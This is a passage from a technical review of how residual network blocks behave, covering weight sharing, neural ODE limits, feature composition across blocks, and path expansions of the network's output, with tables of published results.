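If successive blocks all make the same kind of correction, a single block applied many times should be able to replace them. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, pointed out that a residual network whose blocks share one set of weights is exactly a recurrent neural network, which applies the same function at every time step. They trained small networks like this on CIFAR-10 and found that they kept most of the performance of networks with separate weights. But performance generally suffered unless each time step had its own batch-normalisation statistics.

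Jastrzębski and colleagues shared one set of weights among all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage of the 110-layer network. The activations exploded at the start of training, and the trained network did worse on new images than an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights. They largely solved the problem by giving each repetition of the shared block its own normalisation, with a smaller initial scale.

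| Network | Weights | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 182 layers, shared | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, not shared | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the shared 110-layer network achieved a little under half of the improvement from separate weights. On CIFAR-100 it achieved none, and even a shared 182-layer network achieved only about a sixth of it. The late blocks evidently have something in common but are not identical.

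Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, found a similar difference between an easy and a hard task. They divided each branch's output by the number of blocks, which kept the activations from growing too large, and shared one set of weights among the blocks in each stage. This network reached 95.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 95.5% of an ordinary 101-layer network. On ImageNet it reached 73.1%, compared with 77.8% for the ordinary network. When they copied the ImageNet weights into a network with 100 blocks per stage and let the copies diverge in further training, accuracy rose to 75.1%.

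A trained block can also run more times than it did in training. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep it from exploding. The training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the test loss rose. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. This improvement favours the refinement view, because counting one member of an ensemble repeatedly would only repeat its errors. The effect is tiny, however. There were about 51 borderline images, so the extra steps corrected roughly five of the 10,000 test images.

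### Many small steps: the neural ODE

Dividing each branch's output by the number of blocks, N, also makes it possible to ask what happens as N grows without limit. Block n computes

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (1/N) f(xₙ, θₙ),

where θₙ stands for its weights. With more blocks, each step is smaller, and the activations may approach a smooth curve x(s), where s runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The curve obeys

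dx/ds = f(x(s), θ(s)).

A neural ODE is a model defined by an ordinary differential equation. The residual network approximates the equation by Euler's method, which follows the current direction for a short step and then recalculates it. Neighbouring blocks have to do almost the same thing, but the features can still change between the beginning and the end, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

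For a residual network to approximate a differential equation, its weights must change smoothly with depth, in addition to each block making only a small change. Sander and colleagues give an example in which the branch computes θ² and the weights alternate between +1 and −1. Each block adds 1/N, so the network's N blocks add 1 in total. The differential equation also needs weights at depths between the blocks, which are found by linear interpolation. These weights pass through zero between +1 and −1, where θ² is small, so the equation adds only 1/3 in total. The gap of 2/3 remains however many blocks there are.

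Gradient descent can preserve existing smoothness across blocks. Neighbouring blocks receive nearly the same input and gradient, so if their weights start close together, training changes them in nearly the same way. Sander and colleagues proved this for linear branches and a small initial loss. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to nonlinear branches with a smooth activation function. The extended proof requires the network to start as an approximation to a neural ODE, for instance with the same random weights in every block.

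Networks normally start with independent random weights, which do not vary smoothly with depth. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that such a network, with its branches scaled by 1/√N, approaches a stochastic differential equation before training, so its hidden state undergoes small random changes at every depth. To start near an ordinary differential equation, the network needs weights that vary smoothly with depth and branches scaled by 1/N.

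Measurements of trained weights mostly count against the simple neural ODE. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained networks with up to 10,321 layers and examined how the weights varied with depth. With tanh, a smooth activation function, the weights followed a smooth curve but scaled with depth in a way that leads to a different differential equation. With ReLU, the curve had substantial noise added to it, and removing the noise made the training loss about ten times higher. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest weights did not shrink as depth increased, and the pattern fitted neither an ordinary nor a stochastic differential equation.

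Marion and colleagues also compared starting conditions on CIFAR-10 and judged the smoothness of the trained weights by eye. GELU, which appears in the table, is a smooth version of ReLU.

| Activation function | Starting weights | Smooth after training? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | same in every block | yes | 79.9% |
| GELU | independent | no | 85.7% |
| ReLU | same in every block | no | 88.1% |
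| ReLU | independent | no | 88.4% |

The only one of these networks that resembled a neural ODE was also the least accurate.

Blocks with dissimilar weights can still have similar effects. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) examined the Jacobians of the residual branches. In networks with 8 or 16 blocks, trained on five image datasets, the directions of strongest response lined up across blocks. The branches mainly responded to changes along the same few directions and changed the activations along those directions. In fully connected networks, there were no more of these directions than classes. The activations for a given image moved along a nearly straight line in roughly equal steps. The alignment was absent before training and in networks without skip connections.

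The equal steps follow from how strongly each block responds. Li and Papyan found that the strength at block i was close to 1/i in the later part of the network. In an idealised network where this holds from the start, block i multiplies the activation along the shared direction by 1 + 1/i. An initial value of 1 becomes 2, then 3, then 4, so every block amplifies a feature that is already present by adding the same amount. The effect may be weaker in ordinary networks, because Li and Papyan used a large weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights), which they report strengthens the alignment.

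More recent theory does not require neighbouring blocks to have similar weights. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, starts from independent random weights and scales the branches so that each of L blocks moves the activations by about 1/L. In a network of 1,000 blocks, the activations hardly change over 20 neighbouring blocks, so these blocks all receive nearly the same input. Their random differences partly cancel, and their combined effect depends mainly on their average update. As depth increases, the network approaches what Chizat calls a Neural Mean ODE, a differential equation for this average.

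If each block has M neurons and the number of dimensions stays fixed, the error after a given number of training steps is at most of order

1/L + 1/√(LM).

The first term comes from taking finite steps. The second is the usual error from averaging LM random samples, so depth can make up for narrow blocks, even those with one neuron. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) emphasises that the training of the whole network can approach this limit even though individual layers do not approach limits of their own.

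Here the ensemble and refinement views describe the same network at different scales. Neighbouring blocks average out one another's errors, and the successive averages move the activations along a smooth curve. This result depends on the 1/L scaling, which Cohen and colleagues' convolutional networks did not develop by themselves. The result may be more relevant to transformers, since Chizat cites experiments in which transformers with this kind of scaling performed best at language modelling.

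Even where the theory applies, a network's output can match the smooth limit more closely than its activations do. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, proved that, for convex losses, the error in the output is at most of order 1/L + 1/√(LM) + D/(LM), apart from logarithmic factors, where D is the number of dimensions in the running sum. The error in the activations is of order 1/L + √(D/(LM)). With 64 blocks and D equal to M, the second expression is roughly four times as large as the first, ignoring the unknown constants. The output depends on only a few directions in the activations, so errors in the other directions have little effect on it. Features in those other directions could therefore differ noticeably from the smooth limit even when the network's predictions are close to it.

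### What the order of the blocks can reveal

Refinement differs from averaging in that later blocks need the results of earlier ones. Suppose the correct value of a feature is 13, the estimate starts at 0, and four blocks each move it towards 13 by fixed amounts of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The estimate goes to 8, 12, 14 and finally 13. In reverse order, the same blocks take it to 1, 3, 7 and 15, which is 2 too high. If the four blocks instead estimate the feature independently from the original input, as 12, 15, 11 and 14, the average is 13 in any order.

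The order of the blocks should therefore matter if they refine the same features, but not if they purely average. When Veit and colleagues shuffled blocks within stages, the error rose as they shuffled more, which counts against pure averaging. But a small effect from shuffling would not rule out refinement, because in the idealised version of Li and Papyan's network, each block multiplies the same quantity by its own factor, and the product is the same in any order.

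Researchers have compared the correlations between layers' updates in language models. One could also give several neighbouring blocks the same input and add up their outputs. If the blocks were averaging independent estimates, the result would not change. In the example with the target of 13, all four blocks would push upwards from 0 and reach 15. In Li and Papyan's idealised network, three blocks in sequence multiply an initial value of 1 by 2, 3/2 and 4/3, which gives 4. If all three received the initial value instead, they would reach only about 2.8.

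Damage from either test could also occur because a later block builds a new feature out of one that an earlier block computed. Such a block depends on the earlier result even more than a refining block does.

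## The view that blocks do different work and depth composes features

A later block may depend on an earlier one because it builds a new feature from the earlier block's result. This is the traditional explanation of why deep image classifiers work. Early layers detect edges and colours, later layers combine these into textures and parts, and the last layers combine parts into whole objects. Residual networks can also build features this way, because a branch can compute a new feature from an earlier one in the running sum and add the result, while the skip connection keeps the earlier feature available.

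### From edges to objects

*Network Dissection* (2017) matched individual units in trained networks with visual concepts. In AlexNet, an early plain network, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more part and object detectors appeared in the fifth. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that in VGG-16, a plain network trained to recognise scenes, units two layers before the last convolutional layer matched 28 object classes and 25 parts. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 parts. The part detectors were therefore in place before many of the object detectors, as one would expect if the network assembles objects from parts, but the counts don't show whether the object detectors use the part detectors.

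Residual networks have a similar order. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of every architecture it compared, including residual ones.

Some of this order follows from geometry. A convolution computes each value from a small window of its input, usually 3 × 3 positions, so a value in an early layer depends on only a small part of the image, called its receptive field. The table lists receptive field sizes for ResNet18, the smallest standard residual network, applied to a photograph 224 pixels wide.

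| Stage | Positions | Channels | Width of receptive field at end of stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 43 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 99 pixels |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 211 pixels |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 435 pixels (the whole image) |

A dog 150 pixels wide does not fit in the receptive field of any block in the first two stages. No training could make those blocks detect the whole dog, so they are not interchangeable with blocks in the last stage.

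At each stage boundary, the network shrinks the grid and adds channels, so it loses positional precision but can represent more kinds of feature. This suits a move from edges, which come in few kinds but at many positions, to objects, which come in many kinds. The projection on the skip connection also mixes the old channels into new ones, so features cannot pass through unchanged. This is consistent with the fact that deleting downsampling blocks does more damage than deleting other blocks.

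### Which blocks the network needs

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested how much the training of each layer mattered. They reset one layer of a trained network to its initial random weights and measured the error. In plain networks, the layers whose resetting substantially raised the error were near the input. In residual networks, they were spread over the whole depth, and each stage behaved like a small network.

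Zhang and colleagues also trained networks that kept only the first block of each stage. The table compares these networks' errors with those of complete networks and of networks with one other block reset.

| Dataset | Network | Complete | One block reset (average) | Only the first block of each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 layers | 8.40% | 9.77% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 152 layers | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.23% |
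| ImageNet | 50 layers | 34.74% | 38.54% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | 152 layers | 31.74% | 32.42% | 41.50% |

On CIFAR-10, the 152-layer network, which has 50 blocks, did little better than a network with four blocks. On ImageNet, the 46 additional blocks lowered the error by almost ten percentage points, although resetting one of them raised it by only 0.7 points on average. Resetting blocks one at a time can therefore greatly understate what they contribute together, and results on CIFAR-10 may make blocks look more dispensable than they are on harder tasks. The networks had no batch normalisation, so their errors are higher than usual.

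The 46 blocks would also lower the error if they acted as additional ensemble members or further steps of refinement, so these figures are not enough to determine what the blocks do. Distinguishing these possibilities from composition requires examining the features themselves.

### Skipping, mixing and overwriting

Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, examined how each block changes individual channels. The study relies on feature visualisation, a procedure that generates an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. For each channel, Longon generated one image, X_I, for the value that arrives over the skip connection, and another, X_B, for the branch's output. The mix ratio compares how strongly the two images activate the same channel after the addition:

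M = O(X_I) / O(X_B),

where O is the block's output in that channel. Suppose X_I produces an output of 6 and X_B an output of 2. The ratio is 3, and the output still mainly represents the incoming feature, which has skipped the block. With outputs of 1 and 5, the ratio is 0.2, and the branch's feature has overwritten the incoming one. A ratio near 1 means that the output responds about equally to both, so the channel mixes them.

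Longon measured seven of the network's eight blocks. Overwriting dominated all three downsampling blocks. The other blocks had a broader range of ratios, except the last, where every channel's ratio was below 0.25.

Channels that skipped a block had smaller weights in that block's branch, so the network seems to preserve a feature by keeping the branch's output small. How it removes a feature is less clear. In many overwriting channels, the branch responded to the incoming feature with a negative value, which would help cancel it, but so did the branch in many skipping channels. On natural images, only one of the three blocks Longon tested had the expected difference between the two groups.

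The hierarchy view predicts the overwriting at stage boundaries. The result for the last block is more surprising, because Jastrzębski and colleagues found that late blocks mostly refine existing features. However, a low ratio does not prove that the incoming feature is gone. If the branch's outputs are ten times as large as the incoming values, the ratio can be around 0.1 even though the incoming feature is still part of the sum. The branch may also overwrite a feature with a similar one. Longon did not explain the last block's behaviour, but noted that in its most mixed channels the incoming and branch features had largely converged.

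### Building one feature over two blocks

Some mixing channels combined two sizes of the same pattern, such as a curved cylinder or a black dot. The skip connection brought in a detector for the small version, and the branch, which usually has a larger receptive field, detected the large one. After the addition, the channel responded to both, a property called scale invariance.

Such a channel is direct evidence of a feature built over two blocks. The incoming value, from an earlier block, detects small cylinders, and the current branch detects large ones, so only their sum covers both sizes. The structure is the same as abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computed in two layers.

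In a scale-invariant channel, one half responds to cylinders that the other half largely misses, so adding the two extends what the channel detects. If the addition were ensemble averaging, both halves would respond to the same cylinders.

The mix ratio alone cannot make this distinction. If the skip connection and the branch both carried the same feature, X_I and X_B would be nearly the same image and the ratio would again be close to 1. The case for composition depends on showing that the two respond to different things. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, reports that the natural images that most activated the skip connection did not overlap with those that most activated the branch. The top images for the output often included some from each.

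The composition is simple because the new feature is just the sum of two detectors. To recognise a car from a wheel below a window, a later branch would have to read both features and respond to their arrangement. The mix ratio does not measure whether a branch does this.

The 2024 study counted a channel as scale-invariant if its mix ratio was between 2/3 and 3/2, enlarging X_I made the branch respond more strongly, and shrinking X_B made the incoming half respond more strongly. The 2025 study dropped the shrinking test and found the following numbers of channels.

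| Block | Channels that passed | Share of the block's channels |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, second block | 6 | 9.4% |
| Stage 2, first block | 2 | 1.5% |
| Stage 2, second block | 23 | 18% |
| Stage 3, second block | 46 | 18% |

No channel passed in the other three blocks. The counts are not very stable. In 2024, four channels in the first block of stage 2 had passed both the stricter tests and a version with natural images. Longon warns that results can vary because feature visualisation involves randomness.

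Longon then tested whether these channels help the network recognise enlarged objects. The experiment replaced their outputs with average values and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of randomly chosen channels. Replacing the scale-invariant channels did relatively more harm on enlarged images than on ordinary ones. The effect was small but consistent across five degrees of enlargement. However, the experiment replaced each channel's whole output, so it does not show that the benefit comes from adding the two halves. A more direct test would remove only the incoming half and check whether the network then fails on small objects.

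Longon acknowledges that the 2024 paper's criteria probably let through false positives, because an image can activate a neuron more strongly after enlargement even if the neuron doesn't detect a larger version of the same pattern. Longon suggests checking whether the weights that build the two detectors are also scaled versions of each other. Both studies covered only single channels, so they would miss scale-invariant features in superposition.

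### Features that appear early and late

Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), asked how deep in a network a feature becomes available. They extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet by fitting a dictionary with about five times as many directions as the layer's 2,048 channels.

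For each feature, they then tried to predict its final value from the activations at earlier layers, using only a weighted sum. The quality of the prediction, R², is 0 if the activations are no help and 1 if the prediction is perfect. For a feature with a variance of 1, the complexity score is

K = 1 − (average R² over the layers).

A feature decodable with an R² of 0.9 at each of four layers has a complexity of 0.1, while one with R² values of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 across the layers has a complexity of 0.75.

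The simplest features included lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks, and colours such as those of grass and sky. Features for people and for low-quality images were of intermediate complexity. Features for ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers were among the most complex, and such features could be decoded only late in the network.

Fel and colleagues also compared the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the activations on the skip connections and in the branches. The simple features were persistent, with the skip connections carrying nearly all the information about them from about the third block on. Information about the complex features built up gradually in both the skip connections and the branches.

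Refinement and amplification would also produce a gradual increase, so the increase alone does not show composition. The late appearance of whiskers and insect legs is better evidence, because if all blocks estimated the same features from the same information, the early estimates would be noisy but still detectable. However, a weighted sum can miss information, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their score overestimates complexity if an early layer stores a feature in a form that is hard to read linearly but useful to later layers.

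Individually, the complex features tended to influence the network's decisions less, but removing many of them lowered its accuracy. During training, the most important features became decodable at earlier layers. This suggests that deleting a late block can do little damage on average partly because the most influential features are already in the running sum by then.

### What residual networks gain beyond easier training

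Veit and colleagues attributed the value of short paths to easier training. If that were their only benefit, a plain network that trained equally well should be just as accurate. Comparisons between ordinary networks cannot settle this. For example, *The Effective Depth Paradox* reports 73.2% accuracy for a 34-layer residual network and 71.8% for a plain 19-layer network with a similar average path length. It tentatively attributes the difference to better gradient flow, but the two networks also differ in the functions they can compute.

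Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, argue that this second difference matters. A residual block can return every input unchanged, but a plain ReLU layer of the same width cannot, because ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero. A plain layer can imitate a residual block if it is twice as wide, is followed by another linear layer and receives inputs within a limited range. Half of its neurons then carry the input and the other half compute the branch.

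The proof shows only that the two designs compute different functions, and the residual ones could still be worse. The researchers started from a single trained network, RepVGG-A2, so that differences in early training would not affect the comparison. It has 23 layers, no skip connections around its nonlinear functions, and an accuracy of 76.4% on ImageNet. They replaced each ReLU with a function that multiplies negative inputs by an adjustable slope. At a slope of 0 the function is a ReLU, and at a slope of 1 it is linear and no longer adds to the depth. They then trained the network further with a penalty that pushed the slopes towards 1.

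In one version, every channel had its own slope, so some channels in a layer could become linear while others stayed nonlinear, which created paths of different lengths. In the other version, all channels in a layer shared a slope, so all paths kept the same length. The two versions were about equally accurate until the average path had fewer than 12 nonlinear steps. Below that, the network with mixed lengths was more accurate, and the difference grew as the networks became shallower. On CIFAR-10, the gap appeared only at about four steps. The mixed networks developed a spread of short and long paths similar to a residual network's, although the penalty did not require it.

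The mixture of path lengths seems to matter more than the additional freedom that separate slopes give training. That freedom could also help, because the version with separate slopes can reproduce any network from the other version by making all slopes in a layer equal, so it should do at least as well if training finds good solutions. A control experiment on CIFAR-100 provides the best evidence for separating the two effects. When Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand started from a 56-layer residual network, which already has paths of many lengths, separate slopes brought only a slight advantage above an average of four steps. The advantage was much larger when they started from the same network without skip connections. They caution that networks trained from scratch might behave differently.

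The experiment suggests that long paths are useful alongside short ones, since networks whose paths all had the same moderate length did worse. Information about colour could reach the output along a short path, while a whisker detector might need a long one, which would fit the ResNet50 results. But neither group traced individual features along paths, so this connection is a conjecture.

### Phases without stage boundaries

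In the residual networks above, the changes in resolution might explain most of the differences in what the blocks do. Standard vision transformers allow a test of this because they keep the same number of image patches and dimensions throughout. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations at every pair of layers in several such models. The layers still fell into a few consecutive phases, with activations more similar within a phase than across phases.

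Layers in different phases also did different things. In DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, but using one from a different phase made the model collapse. Jacobs and colleagues then trained a substitute for DINOv2 that had only two distinct blocks, each applied many times in a row. It reached 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and a version with three blocks reached 98%. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that such substitutes still need several distinct blocks and do not fully match the original.

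Nearby blocks can therefore be interchangeable while distant ones do different work. Refinement and averaging explain much of the behaviour of image models within a phase or stage, but a block from one phase cannot replace a block from another. Even a single block in ResNet18 carries some features through, overwrites others and completes a few that an earlier block began. No single view covers a whole vision network. Some features, such as a patch of sky, need only the first few blocks, while others, such as a whisker, form over many.

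## Whether a nonlinear network can be a sum of paths

A network is a sum of paths only if each branch acts on the parts of its input separately, so that F(a + b) = F(a) + F(b). Linear functions have this property, but a branch that contains a ReLU generally does not. The gradient is still an exact sum over paths, but the output is not. A sum of separate paths would miss a feature that depends on several earlier results at once.

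### A result that belongs to no single path

Take a network of two blocks whose running sum is a single number, z. Let the blocks' residual branches be F₁(z) = ReLU(0.625z) and F₂(z) = ReLU(z − 1), and let the input be 0.8. The first branch outputs 0.5, which raises the sum to 1.3. The second branch then outputs 0.3, so the network outputs 1.6. Calculating the four paths separately and adding their outputs gives a different answer.

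| Branches on the path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| none | z | 0.8 |
| first only | F₁(0.8) | 0.5 |
| second only | F₂(0.8) = ReLU(−0.2) | 0 |
| both | F₂(F₁(0.8)) = F₂(0.5) = ReLU(−0.5) | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.3** |

The second branch responds only when its input exceeds 1. Neither the original 0.8 nor the first branch's 0.5 reaches that threshold alone, so the missing 0.3 can't be attributed to any single path. A car detector that needs evidence of both a wheel and a window would work the same way.

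Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that, because the branches are nonlinear, the forward computation of a network with n residual blocks splits directly into only the input plus one term per block. If the branches were linear, it would split exactly into all 2ⁿ paths.

For any one input, we can still write a ReLU network as a sum of paths through individual neurons. Littwin and Wolf use such a formula, in which each path has a gate that equals 1 if every ReLU along it is on and 0 otherwise. In the example, the second branch's ReLU is on, so the branch computes 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3. The 0.8 comes over the skip connection, the 0.5 comes through the first branch, and the −1 is a constant. These terms are not independent, because the ReLU is on only when both the 0.8 and the 0.5 arrive. If we delete the first branch, the ReLU switches off and the second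 branch no longer passes on the 0.8.

Another exact method is to treat the missing 0.3 as an interaction between the branches. *Do ResNets Route?* does this by running a network with every combination of branches switched on or off. For two branches, the interaction is the output with both on, minus the outputs with only one on, plus the output with neither:

1.6 − 1.3 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.3.

For larger sets of branches, the method subtracts what smaller sets already explain. The researchers applied it to ResNet18, which has 8 blocks and 256 combinations, and to ResNet34, which has 16 blocks and 65,536 combinations. Averaging the outputs of all the combinations gave the full network's prediction for only 0.6% of images in ResNet18 and 2.5% in ResNet34. This is a weak test of the path view, because a typical combination lacks half the blocks, and Veit and colleagues' network had already failed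 with 20 of its 54 blocks deleted.

They also squared the interactions and added them up by the number of branches involved. The totals peaked at five branches in ResNet18 and ten in ResNet34, and they concluded that short paths do not imply simple interactions. But an interaction among k branches adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so it tends to be large even when those outputs are unrelated. If the outputs were random numbers of equal variance, the total for k branches in a network with n branches would be proportional to C(n, k)2ᵏ. The average number of branches, weighted by these totals, would then be 5.3 in ResNet18 and 10.7 in ResNet34, close to the measured averages of 5.0 and 9.9. The results do rule out a nearly additive network, in which single branches would account for almost everything, but they are poor evidence that groups of five or ten blocks jointly produce particular features.

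### The Residual Expansion Theorem

In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn derive a sum that allows for nonlinear branches. They multiply each branch by a number λ, so that block i maps its input z to z + λFᵢ(z). If λ is small, each block changes its input only slightly, and a Taylor series can approximate how that change affects later branches.

With two blocks, the first produces z + λF₁(z), and the second adds λF₂(z + λF₁(z)). The Taylor series for the second branch is

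F₂(z + λF₁(z)) = F₂(z) + λF₂′(z)F₁(z) + O(λ²),

where F₂′(z) is the branch's Jacobian at z and O(λ²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as λ². Multiplying by λ and adding the first block's output gives

z + λ[F₁(z) + F₂(z)] + λ²F₂′(z)F₁(z) + O(λ³).

Each additional block contributes one new term in λ and one term in λ² for every earlier block. For n blocks, the result is

z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³).

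This is the Residual Expansion Theorem. The term z is what the network would pass on if it used only its skip connections. In the first-order terms, each branch takes z as its input, as if no other branch existed. Each second-order term describes how branch i's output changes the output of a later branch j. If the final classifier only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, it can act on each of these terms separately.

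The second-order terms contain Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) instead of the composition Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)) because branch j receives z plus a small change, not branch i's output alone, and the Jacobian measures its response to that change. For example, let F₁(z) = z, F₂(z) = z², z = 1 and λ = 0.1. The network outputs 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.1² = 1.221. Since F₂′(1) = 2, the expansion to second order gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 1.22. With the composition F₂(F₁(1)) = 1 instead, it would give 1.21. The two expressions agree when the branches are linear, and the expansion then reproduces the ordinary sum of paths.

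Dherin and Munn say the theorem verifies the ensemble view, and that a deeper network is equivalent to a larger ensemble. The first-order terms fit that description best, because with λ = 1/n their sum is the average of n small models that all take the same input. The second-order terms are corrections to those models, and each still corresponds to a path through two branches.

From the third order on, some terms in the Taylor series correspond to no path. The third-order terms include ones of the form ½Fₖ″(z)[Fᵢ(z), Fⱼ(z)], in which a later branch combines the outputs of two earlier ones, as in the example with the missing 0.3. The theorem therefore preserves the sum by including terms that are not paths, so the objection still holds.

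### Keeping the sum from exploding

The number of terms grows quickly with depth. A network of 54 blocks has 54 first-order terms, 1,431 second-order terms and at least 24,804 third-order terms. Dherin and Munn argue that this growth makes deep residual networks unstable without normalisation, and that scaling down the branches prevents the instability.

If all the terms are similar in size and point the same way, those of order k add up to about (λn)ᵏ/k!. With λ = 1/n, the sum is 1/k! at any depth. With λ = 1/√n, the sum is nᵏᐟ²/k!. In a network of 100 blocks, that is 10 at first order and 50 at second order. By this calculation, 1/√n should be too large.

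To test both choices, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, trying several learning rates for each.

| Branch scale λ | Batch normalisation | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| 1 | no | 85.2% | did not train | did not train |
| 1/n | no | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| 1/√n | no | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

Scaling the branches let very deep networks train without normalisation, as it did in De and Smith's experiments, and scaling by 1/√n worked better than scaling by 1/n. The results are weaker evidence that depth enlarges an ensemble, since only one row of the table improved between 10 and 100 blocks. The drop at 1,000 blocks is harder to interpret because those networks had half as many channels.

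The success of 1/√n makes sense if the terms do not all point the same way. At the start of training, each branch has its own random weights, so the branches' outputs are nearly at right angles. For wide linear networks in this state, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-μP*, calculate that the squared length of the running sum grows by a factor of

(1 + λ²)ⁿ.

With λ = 1, this factor equals 2ⁿ, the number of paths, so the explosion does occur. With λ = 1/√n, it approaches e, about 2.7, as depth increases. With λ = 1/n, it approaches 1, so the branches initially contribute very little.

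Blocks that share weights behave differently from blocks with separate weights. Wang and colleagues compared transformers made of many separate 12-layer stacks with transformers that ran one such stack repeatedly. The separate stacks added nearly unrelated vectors to the residual stream, and scaling them down by the square root of the number of stacks kept the stream's size stable. The repeated stack added positively correlated vectors, which had to be scaled down by the full number of repetitions. The scaling a network needs therefore depends partly on whether its blocks all push an estimate in the same direction, which requires weaker branches, or add unrelated features.

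Training can align the blocks' contributions even if their starting weights are independent, so that independence does not determine which scaling is best. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, by Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), finds that scaling branches by 1/√n gives stable training in very deep linear networks, while leaving them unscaled makes the activations diverge. But *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that a rule based on 1/n worked better for transformers like GPT-2, whose branches contain several layers. Under that rule, the best learning rate stayed the same as depth increased, but it shifted under a rule based on 1/√n. According to Wang and colleagues, other experiments have found that learning rates carry over to deeper networks under both rules.

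### Where the expansion stops working

The theorem requires smooth branches and small updates, and the example with the missing 0.3 has neither. At z = 0.8, the second branch is flat, so its derivative is zero and the second-order term is 0 × 0.5 = 0. All higher derivatives are zero too, so the expansion gives 1.3 however many terms it includes, while the network outputs 1.6.

With λ added to the example, the second branch receives 0.8 + 0.5λ. The expansion is exact as long as λ is at most 0.4, which keeps this input at or below the threshold of 1. Above 0.4, the first branch's update pushes the second branch across its threshold, and the derivatives at 0.8 don't reflect that change. A smooth activation function would make the second-order term nonzero, but the approximation could still be poor if an update carried the input across a sharp bend. In a layer with thousands of ReLUs, some are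 likely to be close enough to their thresholds for even a small update to switch them.

*Do ResNets Route?* tests the small-update condition on trained networks. It proves that, for smooth branches, an interaction among k branches is at most proportional to λᵏ. When the researchers reduced λ from 1 to 0.1 in a trained ResNet18, the average number of branches in an interaction fell from 5.0 to 1.1, as the theory predicts. But reducing λ also changed the network's predictions, which matched the original's on 73% of images at λ = 0.8 and on only 5% at λ = 0.5. ResNet18 as normally trained thus operates outside the range where the low-order terms describe it well. The researchers did not retrain the network at each λ, and one trained with a small λ from the start might rely less on interactions.

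Dherin and Munn's results suggest that weak interactions reduce accuracy. In a network of 16 blocks, test accuracy rose as they increased λ to 1/√16 = 0.25, and training diverged at every larger value they tried. They suggest that 1/n performs worse because it suppresses the higher-order terms too strongly. If so, accuracy improves as the network becomes less like an average of one-branch models. Stopping at second order may also leave a large error at λ = 1/√n, because the number of terms in the O(λ³) remainder grows with depth.

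### Longer paths as training proceeds

A small λ at the start does not guarantee small updates at the end, because training can enlarge the branches themselves. This is the process that Littwin and Wolf studied. In their model, paths of length r have a weight proportional to

C(p − 1, r − 1)βʳ,

where p is the network's depth and β is the overall strength of the branches. In a 100-layer network, the weight is greatest near length 9 for β = 0.1, length 33 for β = 0.5 and length 67 for β = 2. For very deep networks, they proved that nearly all the weight lies in a narrow band around the peak.

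Littwin and Wolf also explained why training might increase β. They analysed a network with paths of only two lengths, in which one skip connection bypasses several layers. Early in training, the short paths reduce the loss quickly. As they near the limit of what they can improve, their gradient shrinks below the gradient through the long paths. Gradient descent then increases the scale of the bypassed layers, which strengthens the long paths. In networks with batch normalisation, this growth occurs in the adjustable factor that multiplies each normalised output. They also observed growing weights in a residual network without batch normalisation.

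On this account, short paths matter most while a network is learning what they can represent, and a feature that needs a longer chain could still form later. The account may also explain why deep residual networks are accurate, which, as Littwin and Wolf point out, the comparison with an ensemble of shallow networks does not explain by itself. However, their proof covers only a small step from a point where the loss is no longer changing with the scale, so it does not show how far the path lengths move over a full training run.

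### Splitting the output by block

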